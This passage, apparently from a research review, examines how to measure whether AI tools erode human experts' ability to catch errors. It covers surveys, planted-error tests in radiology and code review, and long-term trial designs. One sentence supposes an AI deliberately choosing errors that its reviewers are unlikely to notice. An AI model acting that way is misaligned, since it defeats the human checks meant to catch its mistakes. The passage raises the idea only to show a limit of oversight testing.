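In medicine, training posts have increased. The National Resident Matching Program, which places US medical graduates in specialist training, listed 43,237 posts in 2025, up from 41,503 in 2024. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 posts that year, 4% more than in 2024. Radiology was one of the first specialties people expected AI to replace.

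Medicine probably differs from software partly because Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays much of the cost of training posts. A hospital therefore depends less on getting its money back from a trainee's routine work. A software company has no such subsidy and can stop hiring juniors within weeks. Radiology is therefore unlikely to run short of trainees soon, but its trainees could still fail to learn if AI reads the scans before they do.

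### Why headcount is a weak stand-in for skill

Hiring figures don't show how juniors are trained, so they can hide a loss of expertise or exaggerate one. Two hospitals that each train ten radiologists will have identical hiring records even if trainees at one write their own reports before seeing the AI's, while trainees at the other approve the AI's drafts. A firm that halves its junior intake may give each junior twice as much of an expert's time and end up with fewer but better reviewers. At the firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger call adopters, the rate of promotion from junior posts rose very slightly.

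Peer review at ICLR, a large AI research conference, shows how headcount can grow without adding enough people in the roles that need them. Reviewers there assess papers individually, and area chairs weigh up conflicting reviews and help decide which papers get in. Gan and Gan report that submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of reviewers more than doubled because the conference had begun to require authors to review. The number of submissions per reviewer therefore fell by at least a fifth. But the requirement didn't cover area chairs, whose number grew by only 31.9%, so the load on each rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1.

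The harder judgement had become scarcer even though the number of reviewers had grown, so counting reviewers would have given a misleading picture of the conference's capacity to judge papers. The figures also don't show whether the new reviewers were any good, and people who review because the rules require it may not be.

Headcounts of experts also react very slowly to changes in entry. Suppose people need ten years in a profession to become experts and then work for another 30. If entry drops by 20% this year and stays there, the number of experts doesn't change for ten years, then falls by about 0.7% of its original level each year for 30 years, until it is 20% lower. A fall in entry that began now would not show up in a count of senior staff until the late 2030s. Entry figures change immediately, so they are the better warning, even though they don't measure expertise.

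### What clinicians and developers report

Lenharo reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a survey of US health-care workers, published in June 2026, feared losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. Her article doesn't name the survey or give its sample size or exact question, so the figures are hard to interpret. A doctor might say yes because their own reading of scans has got worse, or because they have read about the Polish colonoscopy study.

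Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) asked developers more specific questions in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*. Their 116 respondents, including 89 software engineers and 13 students, were in Bangladesh and regularly used AI coding tools. The researchers found them through professional networks and Facebook groups, so they don't represent developers in general.

A quarter of respondents (25.0%) said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Another 44.8% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it straight away. All but one (99.1%) had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

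The 99.1% figure contains little information because even a low rate of bugs would produce it. If one in every 100 pieces of code a developer accepts has a bug that later comes to light, the chance of having accepted at least one such bug after 460 pieces is 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 99%. Someone who accepts five pieces a day reaches 460 in about three months. Developers also approve faulty code by human colleagues, and the survey has no comparable figure for that. The finding that 78.5% had accepted such bugs more than once or twice is more useful, though it also leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

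The answers about reading varied sharply with experience. In every group with up to seven years of programming, about one in ten said they read every line. Half of those with eight to 15 years said so, as did a similar share of those with more. Experience may teach people to read carefully, or careful readers may be more likely to stay in the job. The two most experienced groups had only 26 and 15 people. If the pattern is real, less experienced developers, who most need practice at finding faults, look for them least.

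Other surveys suggest that engineers' work itself is changing. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed the same 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. Participants said whether they felt they spent more or less time on each of six tasks when using AI, and 82% reported spending less time writing code. Their effort shifted towards directing and checking the AI's work.

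In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 programmers to rate 26 statements twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. The programmers reported that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger less, broke problems into parts less and talked less with colleagues about technical problems. Beginners learn a good deal from all three activities. But respondents saw the two ratings side by side, which may have encouraged them to report a difference, and the differences were largest among people with at least five years' experience, who had already had a chance to learn from these activities.

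### Judging one's own skill loss

Among the developers in Bangladesh, 28.4% felt their own skills were eroding. The true share could be higher or lower, because people have little evidence for judging whether their skills are eroding.

Someone who works with AI every day sees the quality of the finished work, which can stay high while their unaided performance falls. The decline is also gradual, and few people keep a record of how well they used to do. The ability to check work is even harder to judge, because a reviewer who misses an error doesn't know there was one.

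People misjudge even things they could measure with a clock. Mali and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when AI was allowed. The developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, according to Vella and Blincoe. The trial measured speed, which is easier to notice than skill, and with so few people the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

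Self-assessment isn't always inflated, as Contractor and Reyes found with their students. People can also worry about a loss that hasn't happened, so a survey showing that most doctors fear losing their skills is weak evidence that most are losing them.

Surveys are a more reliable measure of what people do than of how skilled they are. Latif and colleagues found that developers who said they read carefully also reported accepting fewer buggy changes, with a correlation of −0.53. Each developer supplied both answers, so a wish to seem conscientious could explain the correlation. The team also watched 14 developers build a small application and asked them, partway through, to explain or change a piece of it. Their understanding of the code depended on whether they had written it or knew their team's conventions, not on seniority, so a questionnaire about job titles would have missed it.

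An employer could ask staff each quarter how many scans they read, or bugs they traced, before looking at the AI's answer. People can report that fairly accurately, and records can often confirm their answers. A team whose number had dropped to zero would be an obvious place to start testing.

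## Testing the skill directly with planted errors

An employer can measure how well staff recognise confident errors by planting known mistakes in otherwise verified work. The employer can't calculate a catch rate from records of ordinary work, but can from this test. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 70%. If they also find 35 errors that nobody planted, the work probably contained about 50 of those, provided they were no harder to find than the planted ones.

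Programmers have long used the same method on software. They make small deliberate changes to a program and count how many its automatic tests detect. Gan and Gan, citing a 1978 paper on planted faults, propose using the method to test people.

### Building the test

A tester first has to specify the kind of error, because a reviewer may be good at finding one kind and bad at finding another. "Mistakes in AI-written code" is too broad to give a meaningful score, but "code that passes its checks but breaks a written requirement" is narrow enough, though some errors of this kind are still much harder to find than others.

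*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested roughly this class of error. In the study, 36 programmers built small Python functions with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%), but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Scores on a test with only two or three errors would therefore depend more on which errors were chosen than on people's skill. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people.

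Asking the programmers how sure they were would have been a poor substitute for the test. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Real AI errors make the best test material because they already look like confident errors. For example, the agent in the study by Ma and colleagues introduced the label leakage itself. Hospitals also keep records of mistakes that staff have corrected. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 4,480 radiology reports with such records from one hospital for *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*. But a collection like this contains only errors that somebody noticed, so it leaves out the ones that are hardest to see.

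When there are too few real errors, the tester has to plant some. For *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a trainee radiologist put errors into 100 reports, and specialists then decided together which errors to keep, leaving 397. They also added 20 reports without errors. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* describes a tidier method, in which the researchers made four copies of each of 256 reports and put a different kind of error into each copy: a mislabelled body part, an impossible finding, an inconsistent diagnosis or an unsuitable recommendation. This lets a tester compare different kinds of error in the same reports.

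Independent experts then have to decide which items are wrong and which are sound. *Surgical and Radiology Trainees' Proficiency in Reading Mammograms* describes an Australian test set for mammogram readers in which a biopsy confirmed every cancer, and at least two senior radiologists agreed on each healthy case over two rounds of screening.

Mistakes in the answer key can make good reviewers look bad. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six AI models review short programs from public benchmarks. The code meant to verify one benchmark never ran its tests, so it passed every program that loaded, including 252 faulty ones. Even after Farrag audited the answers, the models seemed to reject 10.6% of the correct programs. Further checks found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. With the answers corrected, the rate fell to 3.7%.

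When testing people, testers should recheck any "sound" item that a reviewer rejects, because the reviewer may be right. They should also recheck some of the items that everyone accepted. Farrag's search concentrated on rejected programs, so it was more likely to prove reviewers right than wrong.

### Separating missing skill from deference

Each reviewer should judge some items without AI, some with a correct AI answer, and some with a confidently wrong one. Nobody should see the same item twice, so each item appears without AI for some reviewers and with a right or wrong AI answer for others. In the invented results below, each cell gives the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and d′.

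| Reviewer | Without AI | AI answer correct | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80%, 10%, 2.12 | 95%, 3%, 3.53 | 50%, 30%, 0.52 |
| E | 50%, 10%, 1.28 | 55%, 9%, 1.47 | 48%, 11%, 1.18 |
| F | 80%, 10%, 2.12 | 90%, 5%, 2.93 | 75%, 12%, 1.85 |

D has the skill but defers to the AI. Of every 100 errors that the AI calls sound, D misses 50 and would have missed 20 alone, so deference accounts for about 30 of the misses. E misses half of the errors with or without the AI and needs training. E also gains almost nothing when the AI is right, because E ignores it. A test that used only wrong AI answers would make ignoring the AI look like good judgement. F has the same skill as D and makes better use of the AI.

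Reviewers can also miss errors because they are tired or hurried. In the round without AI, testers should therefore give reviewers plenty of time and tell them to expect errors, so that a low score points to a lack of skill. In the rounds with AI, most of the AI's answers have to be right, or reviewers will learn during the test to disregard the tool.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 faults in 12 small programs, most of them problems of structure or documentation rather than wrong behaviour. Twenty-nine developers reviewed programs alone, with a ChatGPT review, or with a review that listed every fault and that they believed an AI had written.

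Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the faults, and so did those given ChatGPT's review, although the review had already pointed out 42% on average. If the developers with the review had searched for the remaining faults as well as those working alone did, they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). This figure is rough because it mixes a mean with a median and assumes that the faults ChatGPT missed were no harder for people to find. The developers with the review also tended to comment on the lines it had picked out, so it probably drew their attention away from the rest. The review hadn't described the rest of the program as sound, and one that did might have had a larger effect.

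### What the checker adds

The same tests can show how much an automated checker contributes. In Gan and Gan's example, staff catch 50.0% of errors without the checker and 91.1% with it, at a false-alarm rate of 5% both times:

without the checker, d′ = 0 + 1.645 = 1.645 and d′² = 2.71

with the checker, d′ = 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993 and d′² = 8.96

The checker therefore adds 6.25 to d′². The tester can also run the checker alone on the same items. If people combine its evidence perfectly with their own, its d′² should also be 6.25, which means catching about 80% of errors at this false-alarm rate.

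If staff with the checker caught 80% instead of 91.1%, they would be doing no better than the checker alone, and their skill would be adding nothing. They might be deferring to the checker or noticing only what it notices. A checker that gives only a pass or a fail can also cause part of any shortfall, because it gives staff less information than a graded score would.

Retesting the checker on recent work would also show whether it has become worse at judging the work while it keeps running. Gan and Gan's economic model leaves out this case.

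### How many errors a test needs

Many employers would find it hard to run a test large enough to detect a modest decline. Suppose an employer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60% between two rounds, at the usual 5% significance level. Each round needs about

(1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 353

judgements of planted errors. Here 1.960 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection.

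The formula treats the judgements as independent, but a good reviewer tends to get many of them right. If each reviewer judges 20 errors and results within a reviewer correlate at 0.1, the total has to be 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, times as large. That means about 1,024 judgements from 52 reviewers. Testing the same people in both rounds can reduce the number of reviewers needed, because stable differences between them cancel out. In the ideal case, where everyone's skill changes by the same amount, about 16 reviewers would be enough.

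Deference can be much easier to detect. If reviewers catch 70% of errors without AI and 50% when the AI is wrong, about 90 judgements in each condition are enough to detect the difference, before applying the same correction.

A score based on 20 errors is too imprecise to decide one person's future. Someone who catches 14 of them might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 48% to 85%. Including more sound items also makes the score more precise. In Gan and Gan's example, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25 with 100 errors and 100 sound items, and increasing the sound items to 400 reduces it to 0.16. False alarms are rare there, so 100 sound items give only a rough estimate of how often they happen.

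### Tests already in use

At many airports, software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. Screeners get frequent feedback on whether they found them. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum catch rate must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a catch rate of 88% at one European airport.

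Fifty-one screeners also rated 600 of these images. They judged that 34% had been badly combined or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for objects lying loose in trays and 8% for objects in bags. Some of the 88% may therefore reflect skill at spotting fakes. The score also leaves out false alarms, so screeners can raise it by sending more bags for a manual search.

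Everyone who reads breast-screening mammograms in the UK has to take part in a scheme called PERFORMS. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes sets of 60 cases, issued twice a year, with more difficult cancers than readers normally see in a clinic. In *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016), 59 new readers caught 72% of the cancers in one set and 726 experienced readers caught 86%. Chen writes that the new readers also cleared fewer of the healthy women, but the paper's percentages show the opposite. Whichever is right, the new readers' d′ was lower by roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

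These scores are somewhat related to how readers perform at work. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?*, compared them with three years of results from 447 readers. Readers who found many cancers at work scored higher than those who both found few cancers and recalled many healthy women. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, an Australian-style test-set study of 41 readers, found that those who caught a larger share of the cancers on the test improved more in real cancer detection (a correlation of 0.69). But those who improved more also tended to raise more false alarms on the test, so part of the link may arise because they were more willing to recall patients.

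US law requires people who read cervical smears to take periodic tests. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* explains that at least three referees and 20 other participants check the reference slides of the College of American Pathologists. Even so, professional bodies have called the testing rules seriously flawed. In *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, they ask for less frequent tests, better-validated slides, different grading, and scores for laboratories rather than individuals. They also want the tests to include the computer aids laboratories have adopted.

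Individual scores are imprecise, which supports the case for testing whole laboratories, though a laboratory's average wouldn't show which staff need training. Including the computer aids makes sense for measuring how well a laboratory performs on a normal day. To learn whether its staff could notice when the computer was wrong, a regulator would also have to test them without it.

### Why people miss rare errors

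People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. When targets are rare, people tend to want stronger evidence before they report one, and they give up searching sooner.

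Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern among specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. Each of the 15 cancers missed at work was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

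The false-alarm rate was 20% at work and 27% in the session, which gives a d′ of about 1.37 at work and 1.79 in the session. The radiologists may have read less accurately at work, not just more cautiously, but with only 50 planted cancers the difference in d′ could be due to chance. The settings also differed in more than how rare cancer was, since everyone in the session knew it was a study.

A better AI system makes fewer errors, so its reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them even if their skill hasn't changed. An employer could mistake that for skill loss. To compare one year with another, a tester should keep the share of wrong items fixed. A test in which half the items are wrong can measure skill, but it will overstate the share of errors the same people catch at work.

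Adding reviewers doesn't always fix the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but it increased misses when targets were rare and most individuals already missed them. For example, if three people each independently catch 40% of errors, a majority vote catches only 35%.

Planted errors can make people better at finding rare errors. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare letter among similar ones. Extra trials that contained the letter, with feedback, raised the catch rate on the ordinary trials without adding false alarms. The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. Reviewers at a company that plants many security holes might therefore get better at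 catching those but not wrong calculations, and the company's score would then be a poor guide to their skill with other errors.

The results aren't always this good. In one experiment in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted targets led people to find more of the real ones, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. People had become more suspicious but no better at telling which images contained a target, so a tester who recorded only the catch rate would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

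### Errors that are too easy, and errors nobody knows about

People who know about a test may read more carefully than usual. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. The programmers may have learned something about such defects or become more suspicious. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a task whose code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with sound code came in between. This suggests that suspicion can fade within minutes, though 11 cases is a small sample.

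Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. Litvak's first set was too easy for AI models. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer caught all five textbook bugs, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, every time. On bugs that required knowledge of the field, its catch rate ranged from 0% to 100%. In one program that used the wrong method to interpolate a rate, the reviewer raised a different issue in all five runs and declared the program correct. People may find different errors hard, but a test of textbook bugs would probably overstate their skill too.

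One safeguard is to show experts a mix of planted and natural errors and ask which are which. If they do no better than guessing, the planted ones are realistic enough. Another is to score reviewers separately on natural and planted errors and see whether the same people do well on both.

Experts can't plant an error they don't know about, and they will mark a flawed item as sound if they share the reviewers' blind spot. A profession that had forgotten how to recognise some kind of error could therefore keep getting perfect scores. Evidence that doesn't depend on expert judgement helps, such as biopsies, later illness, or faults that came to light only when a program failed. Farrag's 79 defects came to light because the programs gave wrong results on some inputs. But this evidence arrives late and covers only errors with visible consequences. Tests with planted errors also don't measure how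 people would cope with an AI that deliberately chose errors its reviewers were unlikely to notice.

### A test for code review

A software company could test whether engineers notice AI-written changes that pass every automatic check but break a business rule, such as charging a customer for a cancelled order. It could use real examples that engineers later had to repair, and plant others of the same kind. For the sound changes in the test, it could use ones that have run for a year without repair, if two engineers from another team also find nothing wrong with them.

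Each engineer might review 80 short changes over several weeks. Forty of them, half faulty, would come without an AI verdict. The other 40 would come with verdicts from an AI checker. Of these verdicts, 30 would be correct, eight would pass faulty changes, and two would flag sound ones. Half the engineers would review the changes with verdicts first, and the other half would start with those without. All of them would have to say what was wrong with each change they rejected, because someone who rejects faulty code for a mistaken reason hasn't caught the error.

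Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent about 11 minutes per task when they fixed the hidden defect. At ten minutes a change, the test would take each engineer about 13 hours, or nearly 700 hours for 52 engineers. That is a lot of engineering time, so most companies would do better to share a set of test changes with other companies or settle for detecting only large differences.

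### A test for radiology

In radiology, a useful test would measure whether radiologists notice when an AI's draft report leaves out a tumour. Many existing tests of radiology reports don't measure this. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors in 200 reports, less senior ones 80.0%, and GPT-4 82.7%. But the errors included spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right, and a careful reader could find some of these without looking at the scan, which may not be possible with a missing tumour.

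The tester could use chest scans with tumours that a biopsy later confirmed, and scans of people who stayed free of cancer for at least two years. Each radiologist would read 60 scans, the same number as in PERFORMS. Twenty would come with no draft, 30 with a correct AI draft and ten with a wrong one. Most of the wrong drafts would omit a tumour, and a few would describe one that wasn't there. Every scan would appear in all three forms across the group of radiologists.

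Suppose radiologists miss 20% of tumours without a draft and 40% when the draft leaves them out. About half of the misses with the draft would then be due to it. Reading a scan without a draft measures unaided performance, so to measure checking skill, the tester could include some faulty drafts by human trainees. Few hospitals have enough radiologists for a test like this, so it would fit best into a national scheme.

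### Planting errors in live work

Tests in a separate session can't show how people perform on an ordinary day, but planting errors in live work can cause harm. A planted fault might reach customers, or a doctor might act on a false report. Evans and colleagues avoided this by creating fictitious patients instead of changing anyone's records, and by blocking official interpretation of the planted cases. A radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned at once that the case was a test. A hospital ethics board approved the study, and all 14 radiologists consented in writing without knowing which cases were planted.

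A software company would need similar protection. It could plant faults only in changes that its systems will refuse to release, whatever the reviewer decides, and keep a list so that someone can remove them all. It should also tell reviewers whether a fault was planted as soon as they respond. Otherwise, someone who finds a real security hole might assume it is another test and not treat it as urgent.

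Live tests also take time from real work, and they take a lot of it if planted errors are kept rare. At one planted error per 100 items, collecting 353 judgements of planted errors would take about 35,000 items. The software company with 802 developers completes roughly that many changes in a month, but a small hospital department might need years. A higher share of planted errors would shorten the test, but it would probably change how people read.

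Staff should know in advance that tests happen and what the employer will do with the results. If reviewers could lose their jobs over a low score, they have a reason to reject anything doubtful and to warn each other about planted errors. Using the scores to decide what training a team needs would reduce both problems.

Where planting errors is too risky, an employer can have a second expert recheck work that the first reviewer accepted. According to *Informatics applied to cytology*, standard practice for cervical smears includes a second review of 10% of negative slides or of those from high-risk patients. This puts no false cases into the system, but it finds few errors. Suppose 50 of 10,000 slides are abnormal and the first reader misses ten of those 50. A random 10% of the negative slides would include about one of the ten, and the second reader would catch it only if they still had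 the skill to recognise it.

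## Following the skill over years and separating its possible causes

One round of tests with planted errors measures how well reviewers catch errors now. To learn whether reviewers are getting worse, and whether AI is the reason, someone has to repeat the tests for years and record how people worked between them. The data companies already collect are a poor substitute because they mostly cover work people did with AI's help.

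### What usage records leave out

AI companies hold very large records of how people use their products. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, draws on more than four million conversations. But these records don't show what people can do without AI. Experiments can measure that, though the largest in Fan's review had about 1,200 participants.

Fan calls this mismatch the stock–formation gap. Usage records mainly cover people using skills they already have (the stock) and contain little about how people acquire new ones (formation). AI use in the Anthropic data is concentrated in occupations that require more education. Even there, the records don't show whether a user is an expert saving time or a beginner skipping practice.

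Joining usage records to ordinary grades doesn't solve the problem. Fan tried this with public data on 181 university students and found that they scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and how much they counted, so AI may not have caused the gap.

A learning platform with built-in tests gives better evidence. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) of 3.2 million interactions on one such platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily answer. They scored lower on supervised tests of what they remembered and higher on unsupervised ones. The unsupervised scores alone would have suggested that students were learning more.

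### Linking usage to later tests

Fan proposes following the same students from their conversations with AI to later tests without it. Students who consented would first take a test of what they could already do. Software would then label each step of their conversations by topic and by who did the planning, writing, checking and correcting, and people would audit a sample of the labels. The later tests would cover the same topics, soon after the work and again after a delay, and would include unfamiliar problems.

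*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a protocol for testing people who judge claims with AI, similarly distinguishes correcting a claim with the AI's help from judging a new claim alone and from improving over several weeks. Each outcome needs its own comparison.

The study would have to be large. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, because everyday AI use varies more than use in an experiment and the software will mislabel some of it. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two equal groups takes about 1,570 people in each, before allowing for similarities among students on the same course.

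Students also choose how they use AI, so Fan adds an experiment in which everyone uses the same AI model, but it is randomly set to give answers, give hints, comment on the student's attempt or mark it.

The proposal is about students, but researchers could adapt it to checking skill. The later tests would use sound and faulty work, and the labels would record whether a person had looked for errors before seeing the AI's verdict. Fan wants students to be able to refuse without penalty, and wants to keep the data from the teachers who grade them. Consent would be harder to arrange at work, because employees may find it harder to refuse a manager. A university or professional body would therefore be better placed than the employer to hold the data.

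### Estonia's trial

The closest work to this proposal already under way is a trial in Estonian schools, running over several months with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the measures, which were developed with the University of Tartu and Stanford University. Software labels moments of learning in anonymised conversations and follows each student over time. The students also take standard tests of abilities such as critical thinking and memory before, during and after their access to AI.

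Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that the work includes a large randomised trial of a version of ChatGPT that asks students questions instead of giving them answers. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half used the app each week. The first findings were due later in 2026. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* reports that the Tartu researchers have since presented work connected to the programme at an OpenAI meeting.

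The trial should show more about this app than about AI in general, because 64% to 90% of Estonian students were already using commercial AI tools for schoolwork. Several months may also be too short, since The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* describes a loss that appeared only in the second year or later. OpenAI is helping to evaluate its own product, so independent researchers should have access to the data.

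Nobody appears to have started similar tracking of professionals' checking skill. PERFORMS, the British scheme that regularly tests people who read mammograms, comes closest. Its scores go back at least ten years, so researchers could use them to compare readers before and after their clinics adopted AI.

### Three ways to follow a skill

Testing the same people repeatedly is the most direct way to find skill loss. Each person is compared with their own earlier results, so lasting differences between people don't matter. But people often get better at a test by taking it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, participants who never asked for AI help improved substantially between the first set of logic puzzles and the last. Such improvement could hide a real decline in a reviewer's skill. New test items reduce the problem, but people may still become familiar with the format.

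Staff who leave can also distort the results. Suppose 100 reviewers catch an average of 70% of planted errors on a first test. Twenty of them, who averaged 50%, leave before the second test. The other 80 averaged 75% on the first test and 70% on the second. The team's average is 70% both times, although the average among those who stayed fell by five points. Comparing only the people who took both tests reveals this decline, but can't show how the skill of those who left changed.

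Even a clear decline in the skill could have causes other than the AI tool. Staff might have become busier, or the work harder, in the same year the tool arrived.

An employer can look for a failure to learn by comparing entry cohorts at equal experience. It might test engineers who joined in 2024 and those who join in 2027, each group after two years in the job. This removes the advantage that earlier recruits have from longer practice. But the tests would take place in 2026 and 2029, so the employer must make sure they are equally hard.

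The people hired can also change. If a company hires fewer juniors in 2027 and picks the strongest applicants, those hires may do as well after two years as the 2024 group did, while learning less on the job. Suppose the 2024 group caught 40% of errors on arrival and 65% two years later, and the 2027 group goes from 50% to 65% with the same false-alarm rate. Without a test on arrival, the employer would see only the equal final scores and wouldn't know that the later group improved by 15 points instead of 25.

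It is too late to create a good baseline for people who started before ChatGPT, because they passed the two-year mark long ago. A fair comparison with them is possible only where someone tested them at the time.

The best way to isolate the effect of an AI tool is to roll it out in random order. Gan and Gan propose a stepped-wedge trial, in which every team eventually gets the tool but a lottery decides when. All teams take the same tests without AI throughout. Suppose every team starts by catching 70% of errors. A year later, the teams that got the tool first catch 60%, and those still waiting catch 67%, with equal false-alarm rates. The three-point fall among the waiting teams must have another cause, perhaps harder test items or a busy year. The teams with the tool fell seven points further, and that difference is the tool's estimated effect.

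Once the last team gets the tool, there is no longer a clean comparison between teams with it and teams without it. If a loss of skill takes two years to appear, some teams would have to go without the tool for longer than that, and few companies would agree. In the software company that He and colleagues studied, only 36 developers in the sample still worked without AI after one of the 2026 model releases, too few to estimate precisely whether AI users gained more than the others from the new model.

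Companies where everyone already uses AI can instead randomise which teams get regular practice without it. Gan and Gan suggest a separate training trial to test whether replacing the lost practice prevents a decline. If the teams that practise keep their skill and the others lose it, lack of practice is a likely cause. If both groups decline equally, either something else is responsible or the practice was ineffective, since equal hours of training don't guarantee equal learning.

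### Estimating how fast skill fades

The economic models assumed a rate at which unused skill fades. Gan and Gan show how an organisation could estimate it from repeated tests. Using the same d′² measure of trained skill as in their economic model, they assume that

next score = q × previous score + skill gained from practice and training

where q is the share of skill that survives from one period to the next. The invented scores below contain no measurement error.

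| Reviewer | Trained skill, first test | Hours of practice between tests | Trained skill, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 4.0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| H | 2.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| I | 4.0 | 20 | 4.2 |
| J | 2.0 | 20 | 2.4 |

G and H got no practice, and each kept 90% of their skill, so q is 0.9. Person I started level with G and finished 0.6 higher, so 20 hours of practice added 0.6, or 0.03 an hour. J's lead over H gives the same figure. With real data, a regression finds the values of q and the practice effect that best fit everyone's scores at once.

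The average score in the table is 3.0 on both tests, so a manager who looked only at the average would see no loss and might cut the practice that was preventing one.

Real scores also contain luck, which makes skill seem to fade faster than it does. Even if nobody's skill changes, people who scored high partly through good luck will probably score lower next time, and people who scored low partly through bad luck will probably score higher. The gap between high and low scorers therefore shrinks, which looks like rapid loss of skill in the regression.

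The distortion can be large. With 100 wrong items and 100 sound ones, Gan and Gan put the standard error of d′² at about 0.8 in their example. Suppose reviewers' true skill has a standard deviation of 1.2. Then the regression gives, on average,

0.9 × 1.2² / (1.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.62

so reviewers seem to lose 38% of their skill each period when they really lose 10%. An employer whose new training took four periods to help would conclude that it needed about 4.1 times its target skill in reserve. The correct figure is 1.37 times.

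Gan and Gan correct for this by scoring the two halves of each test separately. Someone who was lucky on one half is no more likely than anyone else to have been lucky on the other, so whatever the two scores have in common reflects skill. The regression uses the score on one half to predict the score on the other, then uses only the predicted score to explain the next test. In the example, this brings the estimate back to about 0.9, but the estimate is less precise because each half contains fewer items.

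Waiting longer between tests also helps. In Gan and Gan's example, staff with a trained skill of 2.46 who got no practice would lose about 0.37 in one period, less than half the standard error of a single test. Detecting this would take about 75 reviewers in the ideal case where everyone loses the same amount. After four periods the loss would be about 1.18, and ten reviewers would be enough. The regression would then estimate q⁴, so a coefficient of 0.66 would mean reviewers kept 90% of their skill each period.

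The estimated benefit of practice is less trustworthy than the table suggests. Keen reviewers may practise more, and managers may send weak ones for extra practice, so practice could look better or worse than it is. Assigning practice by lottery would solve this. A value for q also doesn't show that AI caused any loss of skill, because skill would fade at the same rate if practice had stopped for some other reason.

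### Routine records that help and mislead

Many employers would prefer to use figures they already have, such as the override rate (the share of AI outputs that staff reject or change). A fall in this rate can mean that staff are deferring more to the AI or that the AI has improved.

Suppose an AI tool is wrong on 10% of items, and staff reject 80% of its wrong outputs and 2% of its right ones. The override rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 9.8%. If a new version is wrong on only 2% of items, the rate falls to 3.6%, although staff judge outputs as well as before. A steady rate can be just as misleading. If staff using the original tool came to reject only 40% of its wrong outputs and 6.4% of its right ones, the override rate would still be 9.8%.

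| Record | Why it can mislead | A more useful version |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | It depends on how often the AI is wrong | Experts recheck a sample of accepted and rejected outputs |
| Reverted changes | Someone has to notice a fault before undoing it | Trace each reversal to the original change and its reviewer |
| Share of changes approved | It can hold steady while review gets more lenient | Count reviews with written comments separately from silent approvals |
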